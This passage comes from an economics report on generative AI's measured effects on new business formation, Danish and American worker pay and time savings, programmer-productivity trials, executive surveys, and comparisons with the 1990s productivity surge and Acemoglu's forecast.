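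Layoffs could also produce new firms, if people who lost their jobs to AI started businesses because they had no better choice. Bena and colleagues checked the founders' careers on LinkedIn. After 2022, founders in exposed categories were more likely to have left fast-growing employers, but no more likely to have left shrinking ones or to have taken a pay cut. Gupta and colleagues found that staff who left exposed start-ups were hardly more likely to become founders. Both results count against the layoff explanation for ambitious start-ups, but they are less informative about people such as a laid-off copywriter who applies for a tax number and works freelance, because freelancers rarely appear on Crunchbase.

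Interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, just as ChatGPT arrived. Higher rates hurt software start-ups that depend on investors, which would hide some of AI's effect. They also hurt builders and manufacturers, which borrow heavily and have low AI exposure, and weaker growth in this comparison group would make the exposed group look better. Gupta and colleagues found the same staff cuts after excluding every firm with venture capital, and after comparing start-ups only with others in the same industry and state. Those checks apply to staffing, and the estimate of 6% more start-ups has fewer controls because it compares whole markets.

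Bena and colleagues also tested whether exposed industries were simply recovering from the pandemic. Their results did not change when they allowed industries with many closures in 2020 and 2021 to follow their own path. Overall, AI probably led some additional people to start firms in the most exposed industries, though the effect could as easily be a few per cent as 20%.

### Applications and employers

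Many people who file business applications never hire anyone, because they work alone or give up, though news reports often treat the number of applications as a count of new businesses. The Census Bureau therefore also estimates how many applications will lead to businesses that pay wages within four quarters. In its October 2026 release of *Business Formation Statistics*, the Bureau reported 534,947 applications for September and projected that 29,022 would lead to employers. *US business applications fell faster than projected employer startups* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives the next release's figures for October as 501,609 applications and 27,867 expected employers. These projections imply that about one application in 18 will produce an employer within a year.

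The ratio of employers to applications in earlier years shows how much the meaning of an application has changed. The table's employer counts come from the Census Bureau's *Spliced Business Formations Within Four Quarters*, and its application counts come from the bureau's discontinued quarterly series up to 2019 and its current series from 2021.

| Year of application | Applications | Employers within four quarters | Share |
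|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 2.50 million | 430,000 | 17.2% |
| 2010 | 2.46 million | 278,000 | 11.3% |
| 2015 | 2.78 million | 294,000 | 10.6% |
| 2019 | 3.48 million | 281,000 | 8.1% |
| 2021 | 5.41 million | 317,000 | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 5.08 million | 298,000 | 5.9% |
| 2023 | 5.48 million | 292,000 | 5.3% |
| 2024 (projected) | 5.21 million | 290,000 | 5.6% |
| 2025 (projected) | 5.62 million | 295,000 | 5.3% |
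| October 2026 (projected) | 0.50 million | 28,000 | 5.6% |

Americans filed more than twice as many applications in 2025 as in 2005, but the Bureau expects the 2025 applications to produce about a third fewer employers. The share of applications that produce employers fell almost entirely before ChatGPT, and it has stayed between 5% and 6% since 2021. AI therefore did not cause the gap between applications and employers, and it did not bring an increase in new employers through 2025. The two application series treat farming slightly differently, but this hardly affects the shares.

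From January to October 2026, the projections average about 28,200 employers a month, 15% above 2025. The rise began in autumn 2025, which fits Gallacher's finding that the link with AI exposure strengthened over time.

These are forecasts, because the Census Bureau's count of actual employers stops with people who applied in December 2023. For later applicants, the Bureau uses a statistical model based on what past applicants did. If AI allows founders to manage without staff, fewer applicants may hire than in the past, and the model will predict too many employers until it is updated with newer data. The Bureau has already lowered its September projection from 29,022 to 28,381.

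Applicants' hiring plans are consistent with this. The application form asks when the business will first pay wages, and giving a date is a strong sign that it will hire. In March 2026, 36,647 applicants, about 7% of the total, gave a date, according to the Bureau's *Business Applications with Planned Wages*. Gallacher found that applications with a planned wage date fell between October 2022 and March 2026 while total applications rose. They fell less in sectors with high AI exposure, which suggests that AI was not the main reason for the decline.

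Few more applicants become employers after the first year. The Bureau expected 29,741 of the June 2026 applications to produce employers within four quarters and 41,042, or just under 8%, to do so within eight.

### Cloud computing as a precedent

Cloud computing made start-ups cheaper before generative AI did. Internet companies once had to buy their own servers before they had any customers. From 2006, Amazon Web Services rented out computing power by the hour, so founders could test an idea for a small fee and pay more only if customers came. Michael Ewens, Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf studied the effect on venture capital in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (2018). Gupta and colleagues summarise the result as a shift to a "spray-and-pray" strategy, in which investors backed more start-ups but long-term performance weakened.

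After ChatGPT's release, venture capital firms that specialised in markets exposed to AI made about 8% more first investments relative to other venture capital firms, and the investments were about 12% smaller. The total they invested did not change significantly. Smaller investments let an investor back more companies and accept that more of them will fail.

Gupta and colleagues expect a better outcome this time because cloud computing reduced the cost of starting a firm, whereas AI reduces staff costs for as long as the firm operates. They report that start-ups with full AI exposure were 21% more likely to raise venture capital after ChatGPT's release and 59% more likely to reach a late funding round. The start-ups' contributions to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, rose by 64%, although the economists could match only a fifth of the start-ups to a GitHub record.

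The comparison with cloud computing is imperfect. Those successful start-ups were founded between 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so it did not influence the decision to start them. The weak results after cloud computing were for investments that cheap servers had encouraged. The equivalent group today is founders who started firms because AI made it cheap, and Gupta and colleagues do not yet have results for them.

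Cloud computing also shows that lower start-up costs don't always raise the national number of new firms. As it spread through the software industry in the 2010s, the number of new American employers stayed at roughly 280,000 to 300,000 a year. Software start-ups are a small part of the economy, and a cheaper server does little for someone opening a restaurant. AI can help with a wider range of tasks, so its effect could be larger, but a restaurant owner still needs a kitchen, a lease and staff.

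### Whether the new firms last

No one knows yet how well firms founded since ChatGPT's release survive. Gallacher notes that a proper study needs the Census Bureau's confidential records, which follow each employer over time, and that the records for the years after 2022 are not yet available. The Chinese study counts firms when they register and does not follow them afterwards. The 7.4% rise in employment that Bena and colleagues found covers firms no more than a year old, so a firm that opened in 2023 and closed in 2025 would count only as a gain. The South African estimate of new firms after the cables arrived, by contrast, subtracted closures.

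In the markets more exposed to AI, Gupta and colleagues found that the number of active start-ups was about 1% higher after ChatGPT's release, alongside the 6% rise in new ones. This is an encouraging sign that new firms survive, because closures reduce the number of active firms, but the data end in early 2025, before the newest firms had much time to fail. On Product Hunt, the growing share of launches without any update for a year suggests that many projects ended almost at once. People who abandon a weak idea after a weekend's work may lose very little, so a high failure rate among such projects would not prove that they were a waste.

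American firms founded in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, will turn five in 2028. The larger group founded in the 2026 surge, whose founders had much better models, will turn five in 2031.

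## What firms and payroll records report

Most people work for firms that were in business before ChatGPT, so a large rise in national output would have to come mainly from those firms. Trials have found that AI can save their staff time, but that time only matters to the economy if it leads to more output, higher pay or shorter hours. Payroll records, surveys of executives and factory data each cover some of these outcomes, and so far they show much smaller gains than the trials would suggest.

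### Danish workers and their pay

The best payroll evidence comes from Denmark, where the authorities record every employee's earnings, hours and occupation each month. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked these records to surveys they ran in late 2023 and late 2024. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered each survey, all in 11 occupations suited to chatbots, including accounting, journalism, clerical work, software development and teaching.

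Users reported saving about 25 minutes on days they used a chatbot, but the typical user did so only every third or fourth day. Across all users, the saving averaged 2.8% of work hours, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. Marketing staff whose employers encouraged AI use saved 6.8%, while teachers whose schools did not encourage it saved 0.6%. The trials that found gains of 15% or more mostly covered jobs where chatbots help most, and gave people tasks where they could use the tool constantly.

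To see whether the saving raised pay, Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with similar non-users in the same occupations before and after November 2022, using difference-in-differences. Users earned about 7% more than non-users, but the gap existed before ChatGPT and did not widen afterwards. The estimated effect on earnings was close to zero, and its confidence interval ruled out an average effect larger than 1% by June 2024. Hours and hourly wages did not change either. Estimates for single occupations were less precise, generally ruling out only effects above 6%.

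Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) extended the records to December 2024 in an updated paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. The estimates were again close to zero, although the new confidence interval rules out only effects larger than 2%. Pay rose no faster for daily users, early adopters or people who said they saved more than an hour a day. The same was true of staff whose employers encouraged chatbot use, supplied a chatbot and provided training.

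These intervals rule out a full 2.8% rise in users' pay, but the wider one allows for an undetected rise of up to two-thirds of that. The 2025 paper's stronger claim, that only 3% to 7% of the time saved turned into higher pay, is based on workers' own answers about both time and pay. At the upper rate, a marketing worker who saved 6.8% of her hours would earn about 0.5% more. About 97% of workers said that chatbots had not affected their pay, which makes a large hidden effect unlikely.

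Employers may be slow to reward staff for time they save on their own initiative. In the later paper, 85% of users said they spent the time saved on other job tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Some of those tasks existed only because of AI. Checking AI output and making sure people used AI properly made up 35% of the new AI-related work that people described. Many teachers reported looking for homework that pupils had written with AI, and about one in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work because of the technology. This new work can cancel out the time saved, as when a teacher saves an hour on lesson plans and then spends it looking for AI-written essays.

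The Danish study does not measure output, because the firms' accounts available to the researchers stopped in 2022. If employers got more work for the same pay, the payroll records would not show it. Comparing users with non-users would also miss any effect AI had on both groups. Humlum and Vestergaard found little sign of such an effect, since the 11 occupations kept a steady 20% of the country's hours and earnings. The payroll records end before AI agents came into wide use, so they may be of little use for judging how workers with current tools are faring.

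### Young workers and people who changed occupation

In Denmark, as in the United States, jobs for people aged 22 to 25 have declined in several occupations suited to AI, including software development and customer support. Humlum and Vestergaard compared Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that didn't and found no difference in how the share of young staff changed, with a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, so chatbot use could explain at most 0.14 percentage points (0.43 × 0.33) of a total fall of about 0.6 points. The comparison would miss firms that stopped hiring because they expected to use AI later.

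The only clear difference was in who changed occupation. By December 2024, chatbot users had increased their work in their latest occupation by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users. The link was strongest among IT support staff, followed by office clerks. It did not appear among teachers and accountants, whose jobs require years of formal education. This pattern is consistent with chatbots giving newcomers knowledge they would otherwise lack, but people new to a job may also have more reason to consult a chatbot.

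The earnings of chatbot users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. That comparison is biased in AI's favor, because people often change occupation for better pay, and most of the comparison group did not change occupation. A fairer test would compare these users with people who changed occupation without using chatbots.

### From hours saved to output in the United States

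The latest American figures show how a saving for users becomes a smaller one for the whole workforce. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026), from the St. Louis Fed's data service, puts the time saved at 2.17% of all working hours, counting non-users as zero. Dividing 2.17 by 0.392 gives the average saving among users, which is about 5.5% if they work the same hours as everybody else:

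share of workers using AI × share of their hours saved = share of all hours saved

39.2% × 5.5% = 2.2%

In a 40-hour week, the average AI user saves a little over two hours. The average across all workers, including those who don't use AI, is about 52 minutes, or 2.2% of hours. In the last quarter of 2024, that share was 1.41%, and *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) found that users reported saving 5.4% of their own hours. Because each user saves about as much now as then, most of the growth since has come from more people using AI.

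The time saved raises output per hour by 2.2% only if workers use all of it to produce extra output of the same value. If they use only part of it, the gain shrinks in proportion.

| Part of the saved time that becomes extra output | Gain in output per hour |
|---|---|
| All | 2.2% |
| Half | 1.1% |
| A quarter | 0.5% |
| A tenth | 0.2% |

A worker who finishes early and goes home also raises output per hour, as long as her employer records the shorter day. These figures are totals for all AI use so far, while productivity growth measures the change from one year to the next. Time savings rose by about half a percentage point a year between late 2024 and mid-2026, so even if workers had turned every saved hour into output, they would have added only about half a point a year to productivity growth.

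Workers may overstate the time AI saves them. They used it in 6.3% of all working hours, and said that without it they would have needed 2.17% more hours in total to do the same work, which would mean they did about a third more per hour with AI. The customer support agents gained 15%, and the early trials that Bick, Blandin and Deming reviewed found gains of around 25%. Better models could explain some of the difference, but workers may also misjudge how long their work would have taken without AI.

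### Programmers who thought they were faster

Software developers in one trial were wrong about whether AI had made them faster or slower. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 programmers for METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. They worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years.

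They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing faults, which took about two hours on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded how long each task took, and the researchers calculated:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

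Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. At these rates, a task that takes two hours without AI would take about 2 hours 23 minutes with it, but the programmer would believe it had taken 1 hour 36 minutes.

The slowdown may not apply widely. The programmers knew their projects unusually well, the projects had strict quality standards, and more than half of the programmers had never used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues caution that AI could help in other settings, and that better models could help even in this one. The more general finding is that the programmers' estimates of AI's effect differed by 39 percentage points from what their own records showed. They could log how long a task took, but to judge the effect of AI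 they had to imagine how long it would have taken without it, as the American survey asks workers to do.

A second trial, begun in August 2025 with newer tools, gave more favourable but much less reliable results. METR (2026) reported in February that ten of the original programmers took 18% less time when they could use AI (range 38% less to 9% more), while 47 new recruits took 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more).

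Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, which made its effect harder to measure. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken. Since the missing tasks were the ones on which AI would have saved the most time, METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. It also thinks AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier. The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current tools, though people could still be overestimating the time AI now saves them.

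A survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) published in May shows another way to overstate the benefit. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated an increase of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. Speed and value differ because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might use it to build an interactive chart that would have taken days by hand, but that she would not have thought worth making without AI. Counting those days as time saved exaggerates the benefit.

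Even the estimates of value may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest figures of any group. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could see public results of the work in two cases, and judged both claims exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the survey probably attracted keen users.

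No one knows how much of this applies to the American workforce, since programmers differ from most workers and the national survey is much more representative. But if workers actually saved half of what they report, and half of that saving became extra output, the 2.2% gain would shrink to about 0.5%.

### What executives see in their firms

Executives know what their firms sell and how many people they employ, so they may notice gains that individual workers cannot judge. In their four-country survey, run from November 2025 to January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues also asked executives how AI had affected their firms. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of executives said it had not affected labour productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% saw no effect on employment. This means that at most about one in six firms using AI had noticed an effect on productivity.

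The average gain over those three years was 0.29%, according to NBER's summary. For the next three, the executives forecast that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%. They expected about two-thirds of that reduction to come from hiring fewer people. American executives forecast a productivity gain of 2.3%, while American employees expected 0.9% and, unlike the executives, thought their firms would employ more people.

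A survey over almost the same weeks found much larger gains. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, questioned 748 American financial executives, most of them chief financial officers. On average, the executives said AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025 and expected it to add 3.0% in 2026.

| | Four-country survey | American financial executives |
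|---|---|---|
| Respondents | Nearly 6,000 | 748 |
| Past gain in labour productivity | 0.29% over three years | 1.8% in 2025 |
| Expected gain | 1.4% over three years | 3.0% in 2026 |
| Expected change in employment | −0.7% over three years | A fall of less than 0.4% in 2026 |

Part of the difference comes from who answered. American executives were also the most optimistic in the four-country survey, but their 2.3% was a forecast for three years. The 1.8% is also a simple average that counts each firm equally, whatever its size or industry. Most of the 748 came from a regular survey panel, and the rest from a professional association, companies listed on Nasdaq and graduates of Duke University, which helps run the panel. This group may overrepresent firms that follow new technology closely. Baslandze and colleagues reweighted their data to match the American economy only when they estimated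 national totals.

The way the researchers asked about AI probably matters too. An executive who has just reported a company's AI spending may be reluctant to put that year's gain at zero. Asked about the past three years, the same person might reasonably say that little had changed. Neither paper tests this explanation.

For a more demanding measure, Baslandze and colleagues also asked how much AI had changed each firm's revenue and number of employees, then calculated the change in revenue per employee. By this measure, the gain in 2025 was about 0.8% in finance and other highly skilled services, and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services. They expected the gains to roughly double in 2026.

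If AI lets the staff of a firm with $10 million in revenue do 1.8% more work, but customers spend only $50,000 more and the number of staff stays the same, revenue per employee rises by 0.5%. The rest of the extra work might go into better service that the firm doesn't charge for, or customers might pay for it later. Baslandze and colleagues favour the second explanation, but METR's trial suggests a third, that part of the 1.8% gain isn't real.

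The researchers also found that capital deepening, or more equipment and software per worker, accounted for little of the rise in revenue per employee. Small firms mostly pay for AI through subscriptions, and the median firm expected to spend only $35,000 on AI in 2026. The rest of the gain resembles total factor productivity, but it may also include higher prices because the researchers calculated it from revenue. The gains were most closely linked to developing new products and reaching customers, rather than to cutting costs alone, so some of the extra revenue may be sales taken from rivals.

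### The dip before the gain

Executives who have seen almost no gain but expect one soon might be describing the early dip of the productivity J-curve. Suppose 100 people produce $10,000 of goods an hour, and their employer moves four of them to training colleagues and rewriting procedures. Output falls to $9,600 an hour, a 4% drop in measured productivity. If the new procedures later raise everyone's output by 10% and the four return to their old jobs, the firm produces $11,000 an hour.

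Part of the dip in this example comes from accounting, because the firm's sales figures leave out something useful that the four people produced. A new technology can also disrupt production itself. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for both effects in Census Bureau data on American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. Factories that adopted AI became less productive at first and, according to the Census Bureau's version of the paper, also less profitable.

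The factories built up more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and shed workers. In MIT Sloan's *The 'productivity paradox' of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*, McElheran says that "AI isn't plug-and-play." McElheran and colleagues conclude that the losses came from the cost of adapting, not only from poor measurement.

Early adopters that got through the initial dip grew faster on average than other manufacturers over time. Their average growth overstates what a firm could expect when deciding whether to adopt if some adopters did not get through. The study covers industrial AI, and its data end the year before ChatGPT's release. A chatbot costs little to install and does not require a firm to rebuild a production line, so the dip could be shallower. The gain could also be smaller until firms reorganise their work, though the start-ups that learned how others had done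 so reported higher revenue within a three-month programme.

Humlum and Vestergaard think Danish firms may be in such a dip. About a quarter of the new AI-related tasks that workers described involved fitting the tools into existing work, an investment that should raise productivity later. But after two years, the workplaces that had invested most, through encouragement, a company chatbot and training, were not hiring more or fewer people than others, and their staff earned no more. A J-curve could explain this, but so could a chatbot that saves only an hour a week of low-value work. The firms' accounts for the years after 2022 could help to distinguish these explanations, because under the J-curve the workplaces that invested first should start to produce more per hour than the rest.

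## American productivity in the 1990s and now

Economists who expect generative AI to raise productivity only after a long delay usually point to the American productivity surge of 1995 to 2004, which came decades after firms began buying computers. The surge is also the main evidence that the internet raised productivity across a whole economy, so AI would have to produce a gain of similar size to match the internet.

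### Where the surge came from

*The Recent Rise and Fall of Rapid Productivity Growth* (Fernald and Wang, 2015) estimates that output per hour grew about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to 1995. The rate more than doubled between 1995 and 2003, then fell back to roughly its old level. Eight years of growth at 3% instead of 1.5% would leave output per hour about 12% higher, and the country kept that gain after growth slowed.

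Economists trace such changes to their sources with growth accounting, which splits the growth into three parts:

growth in output per hour = contribution of more equipment per hour + contribution of a more skilled workforce + growth in total factor productivity

They measure the first two and treat the rest as total factor productivity, which reflects inventions and better management but also any errors in the data.

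The breakdown below compares 1996–1999 with 1991–1995. The San Francisco Fed (2001) published it, based on estimates by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel. Information technology here means computers, software and communications equipment.

| Source of the faster growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Firms using more information technology | 0.45 |
| More efficient production of information technology | 0.37 |
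| More efficient production of everything else | 0.30 |
| Other | −0.10 |
| Total (parts do not add up exactly because of rounding) | 1.04 |

The largest part came from buying the equipment. Computer prices were falling by nearly 28% a year in the late 1990s, so firms gave their staff far more computing power for the same money. The second part came from the factories that made the chips and computers. Fernald and Wang found that producers of information technology accounted for more than half of the growth in total factor productivity in the late 1990s, although they made up only 5% of the economy. The rest of the economy contributed 0.30 points. Using computers well could have added at most that much to efficiency in those years, because the figure also includes improvements unrelated to computers.

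Other evidence suggests that buyers of information technology did benefit. According to *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, productivity growth sped up by about one percentage point more in industries that used the technology intensively than in others.

None of these figures isolates the internet's contribution. They put web servers and payroll computers in the same category, and better chips raised productivity whether or not their buyers went online. More than a third of the speed-up came from making the equipment, which has little to do with access to knowledge. The claim that the internet raised productivity is based on this surge, but the internet's share of it is unknown.

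### A second wave, and why it ended

Productivity growth rose further for several years after 2000, even though technology companies collapsed and firms cut their spending on computers. Many analysts had expected it to slow. *Explaining a Productive Decade* (Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh, 2007) found that the contribution of information technology shrank, but faster growth in total factor productivity in the rest of the economy more than made up for it.

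One explanation is that firms had needed time to reorganise around the computers they bought in the 1990s. Fernald and Wang's figures support this, because industries that used information technology intensively made unusually large contributions to total factor productivity growth between 2000 and 2004. But Oliner and colleagues found that an industry's stock of such equipment predicted changes in its productivity growth in the 1990s but not after 2000. They also found that industries whose profits had fallen most tended to have the largest productivity gains, which suggests that some of the growth came from cutting costs. They attribute some of it, too, to workers and materials moving between industries. A delayed benefit from computers is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation of the second wave.

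The surge faded before the recession of 2007 to 2009, so the financial crisis did not end it. Fernald and Wang trace the slowdown to the industries that make information technology or use it heavily. Retailers, for example, had largely finished reorganising by the early 2000s, and later improvements were smaller. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, add that much of the manufacturing of information technology moved abroad. By 2012 the share of American business output from making computer hardware, communications equipment and semiconductors had fallen by more than 70% from its 2000 peak.

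From 2004 to 2012, information technology still contributed 0.64 percentage points a year to productivity growth, more than a third of the total. That was slightly less than it contributed before 1995 and much less than it contributed in the decade between. If AI follows the same path, the United States would get several years of faster growth and a lasting rise in output, but not permanently faster growth.

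Forecasters did not predict the slump. In 2007 Oliner and colleagues expected productivity to grow about 2.25% a year, within a range of 1.25% to 3.25%, but growth averaged 1.5% over the next twelve years. Their overestimate is a reason for caution about forecasts of AI's effect, because they had studied the surge as closely as anyone.

### Where productivity stands now

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the revised release for the third quarter of 2026, has the latest official figures for businesses outside farming.

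| Period | Growth in output per hour, annual rate |
|---|---|
| Early 1947 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone | 4.9% |

Productivity growth is clearly faster than in the 2010s, but it is close to the average since 1947 and well below the 3% or more of the earlier surge. Because output per hour has grown 2.3% a year instead of 1.5%, it is now about 5% higher than it would otherwise have been. The earlier surge lasted a little over a year longer and added more than twice as much.

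Generative AI cannot explain all of the improvement. The current period starts almost three years before ChatGPT's release and includes the pandemic. Since late 2024, the time savings workers report could have added at most about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth.

The 4.9% growth in the latest quarter is the highest since 2020, but a single quarter shows little about the trend. The Bureau revised that figure up from its first estimate of 3.6% a month earlier, and also raised growth over the year from 2.1% to 2.4%. Over the year, output per hour rose 5.0% in corporations outside finance but fell 0.1% in manufacturing.

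Hourly pay rose 0.7% over the year after inflation, while output per hour rose 2.4%. The share of output that goes to workers fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The figures do not show whether AI contributed to this.

### Whether a boom has begun

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) tests whether the recent figures mark the start of a new surge. It uses a statistical model in which the economy is always in a period of either high or low productivity growth. Nobody can observe directly which period the economy is in, so the model estimates the probability of each from past growth rates.

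Suppose, as an invented example, that growth exceeds 2% in 80% of the years in a high-growth period and in 40% of the years in a low-growth one. An economist who starts with even odds and sees one year of growth above 2% should put the probability of a high-growth period at 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. A second such year would raise it to 80%, and a slower year after that would lower it to 57%. The real model uses quarterly data and allows the economy to switch between periods.

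Using data through the end of 2025, the model estimated a 57% probability of a high-growth period based on output per hour, but only 21% based on total factor productivity.

The economists then gave the model only the data up to 1997, two years into what is now recognised as a surge. Both probabilities were rising, and the one based on output per hour was again higher, but neither was high enough to be conclusive. Their figures include the government's later revisions, so the surge was even harder to detect at the time. Daly (2026) recalls in *The AI Moment?* that the data published in 1995 and 1996 showed no speed-up, and that later revisions showed one. Alan Greenspan, who then chaired the Federal Reserve, distrusted the official numbers because they did not fit what companies were telling him. Trucking firms, for example, were using satellite positioning to reduce trips with empty trucks.

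The 1997 test is good evidence that weak statistics do not rule out a boom, but much weaker evidence that one is coming, because it compares the present with a single episode that is known to have ended well. A fairer test would also count how often similar signals appeared and then faded. Daly, who heads the San Francisco Fed, thinks much depends on whether firms redesign their work. She argues that banks save time by using AI to check loan documents, but that they are like a factory owner who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and left the factory floor as it was.

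### How data centres can raise one measure and not the other

More equipment per worker can raise output per hour without raising total factor productivity, as an example with a data centre shows.

Suppose a company's staff work 10,000 hours and produce $1 million of services, or $100 an hour. Labour accounts for 65% of that income and capital (equipment and buildings) for 35%. The company then rents space in a data centre, which raises its capital by 20%, while its staff work the same hours. Growth accounting predicts that output will rise by 35% × 20%, or 7%.

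| Actual rise in output | Output per hour | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | up 5% | down 2% |
| 7% | up 7% | unchanged |
| 9% | up 9% | up 2% |

In the first two cases the staff produce more only because the company bought more equipment. The San Francisco Fed thinks something similar is happening in the national figures, as firms spend heavily on AI systems and data centres. This kind of growth lasts only as long as firms keep increasing their equipment faster than hours worked.

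Total factor productivity may also look worse than it is during an investment boom, because the productivity J-curve starts with a dip. Oliner and colleagues adjusted their figures for the cost of installing new equipment.

Today's boom also differs from that of the 1990s in where the equipment is made. When American factories learned to make better chips, they raised American total factor productivity directly. An American firm that now imports a faster chip gets better equipment, but the gain in manufacturing efficiency counts toward the productivity of the country where the chip was made. Imported chips therefore raise American total factor productivity only if the firms that buy them use them to become more efficient, which is the step that took longest last time.

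### Whether the gains came from industries that use AI

Output per hour grew by about 2.5% a year between late 2022 and mid-2025, against 1.2% in the 2010s, according to Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. If AI were behind this improvement, the industries that use it most should have driven it. The study compared industries' productivity with the share of their firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI.

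Industries that used AI more did grow faster. The line that best fits the data is:

yearly growth in output per hour (%) = 0.80 + 0.20 × percentage of firms using AI

An industry in which 10% of firms used AI would grow by 2.8% a year, and one in which 20% did would grow by 4.8%. AI use accounts for 19% of the variation in growth between industries. But the two-point difference is too large for AI to be the whole cause. American users report saving about 5.5% of their hours, so if ten more workers in every hundred used AI, an industry would save about 0.55% of its hours in total, far less than two percentage points every year. Some of these industries were already ahead before ChatGPT. Information and professional services were among the four largest contributors to growth in the 2010s as well.

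The economists therefore asked whether AI use predicted how much an industry's contribution to national growth had changed since the 2010s. AI use accounted for less than 3% of the variation. Manufacturing's contribution, for instance, rose more than the information industry's, although fewer manufacturers reported using AI.

The study shows that most of the improvement up to mid-2025 came from somewhere other than AI, or from AI in ways that the survey did not record. The Census Bureau's older, narrower question missed some uses of AI. The result also doesn't rule out large gains in small industries, because an industry's contribution to the total depends on its size as well as its growth. Growth was concentrated, and the industries that contributed least, which together made up about 64% of the economy, added nothing on balance.

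### Acemoglu's estimate

The most cited forecast of AI's effect on the whole economy is a small one. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a result known as Hulten's theorem. If a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the gain to the economy is approximately:

rise in total factor productivity = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

If a household spends 5% of its budget on electricity and switches to a supplier that is 20% cheaper, it saves 1% of its budget. The same arithmetic applies to a country.

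Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, started from an estimate that AI could do about 20% of the work in the economy. He assumed that firms would find it worth automating 23% of that within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. Trials suggested that AI cuts the labour cost of a task by about 27%. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is about 15%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives a productivity gain of 0.7% over a decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

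Acemoglu considers even that estimate too high, because the trials covered tasks that are easy to learn and whose results anyone can check, while much other work depends on context and has no clear measure of success. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his forecast as roughly 0.55% over the next decade.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), a Penn Wharton Budget Model study, used the same formula but put the exposed share at 40%. Both economists used the same classification of tasks by how much of each AI could do, but Acemoglu counted only tasks that AI could do almost entirely, while Arnon also counted tasks that AI could do 50% to 90% of. The last row of the table uses invented figures for a decade in which AI becomes much cheaper and more capable.

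| | Work exposed | Share of it worth automating | Tasks affected | Cost saving | Gain over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 20% | 23% | 4.6% | 15% | 0.7% |
| Arnon's wider exposure | 40% | 23% | 9.2% | 15% | 1.4% |
| More capable AI (invented) | 40% | 50% | 20% | 25% | 5.0% |

Arnon himself projects a gain of 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. His projection also allows for gradual adoption, improving tools and the growth of exposed industries. The yearly boost peaks at 0.2 percentage points in the early 2030s and then fades. Another paper that starts from Acemoglu's method estimates a boost of 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year, according to the abstract quoted by himaginary (2025) in *奇跡か伝説か?*, a Japanese economics blog. The top of that range is about thirteen times Acemoglu's figure.

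The weakest input is the 23% that both Acemoglu and Arnon use. It comes from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images), which often needs cameras and a system built for each workplace, while a chatbot needs neither. Recent surveys also suggest that 23% is too low. Acemoglu's figures imply that AI will save about 1.2% of labour costs over ten years (4.6% × 27%). By mid-2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's release, American workers reported savings equal to 2.17% of all work hours. Even if the true saving were half that, AI would already have saved most of what he expected over ten years. Not all of the saved time becomes output, but the share of tasks affected looks larger than he assumed.

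### What the estimate leaves out

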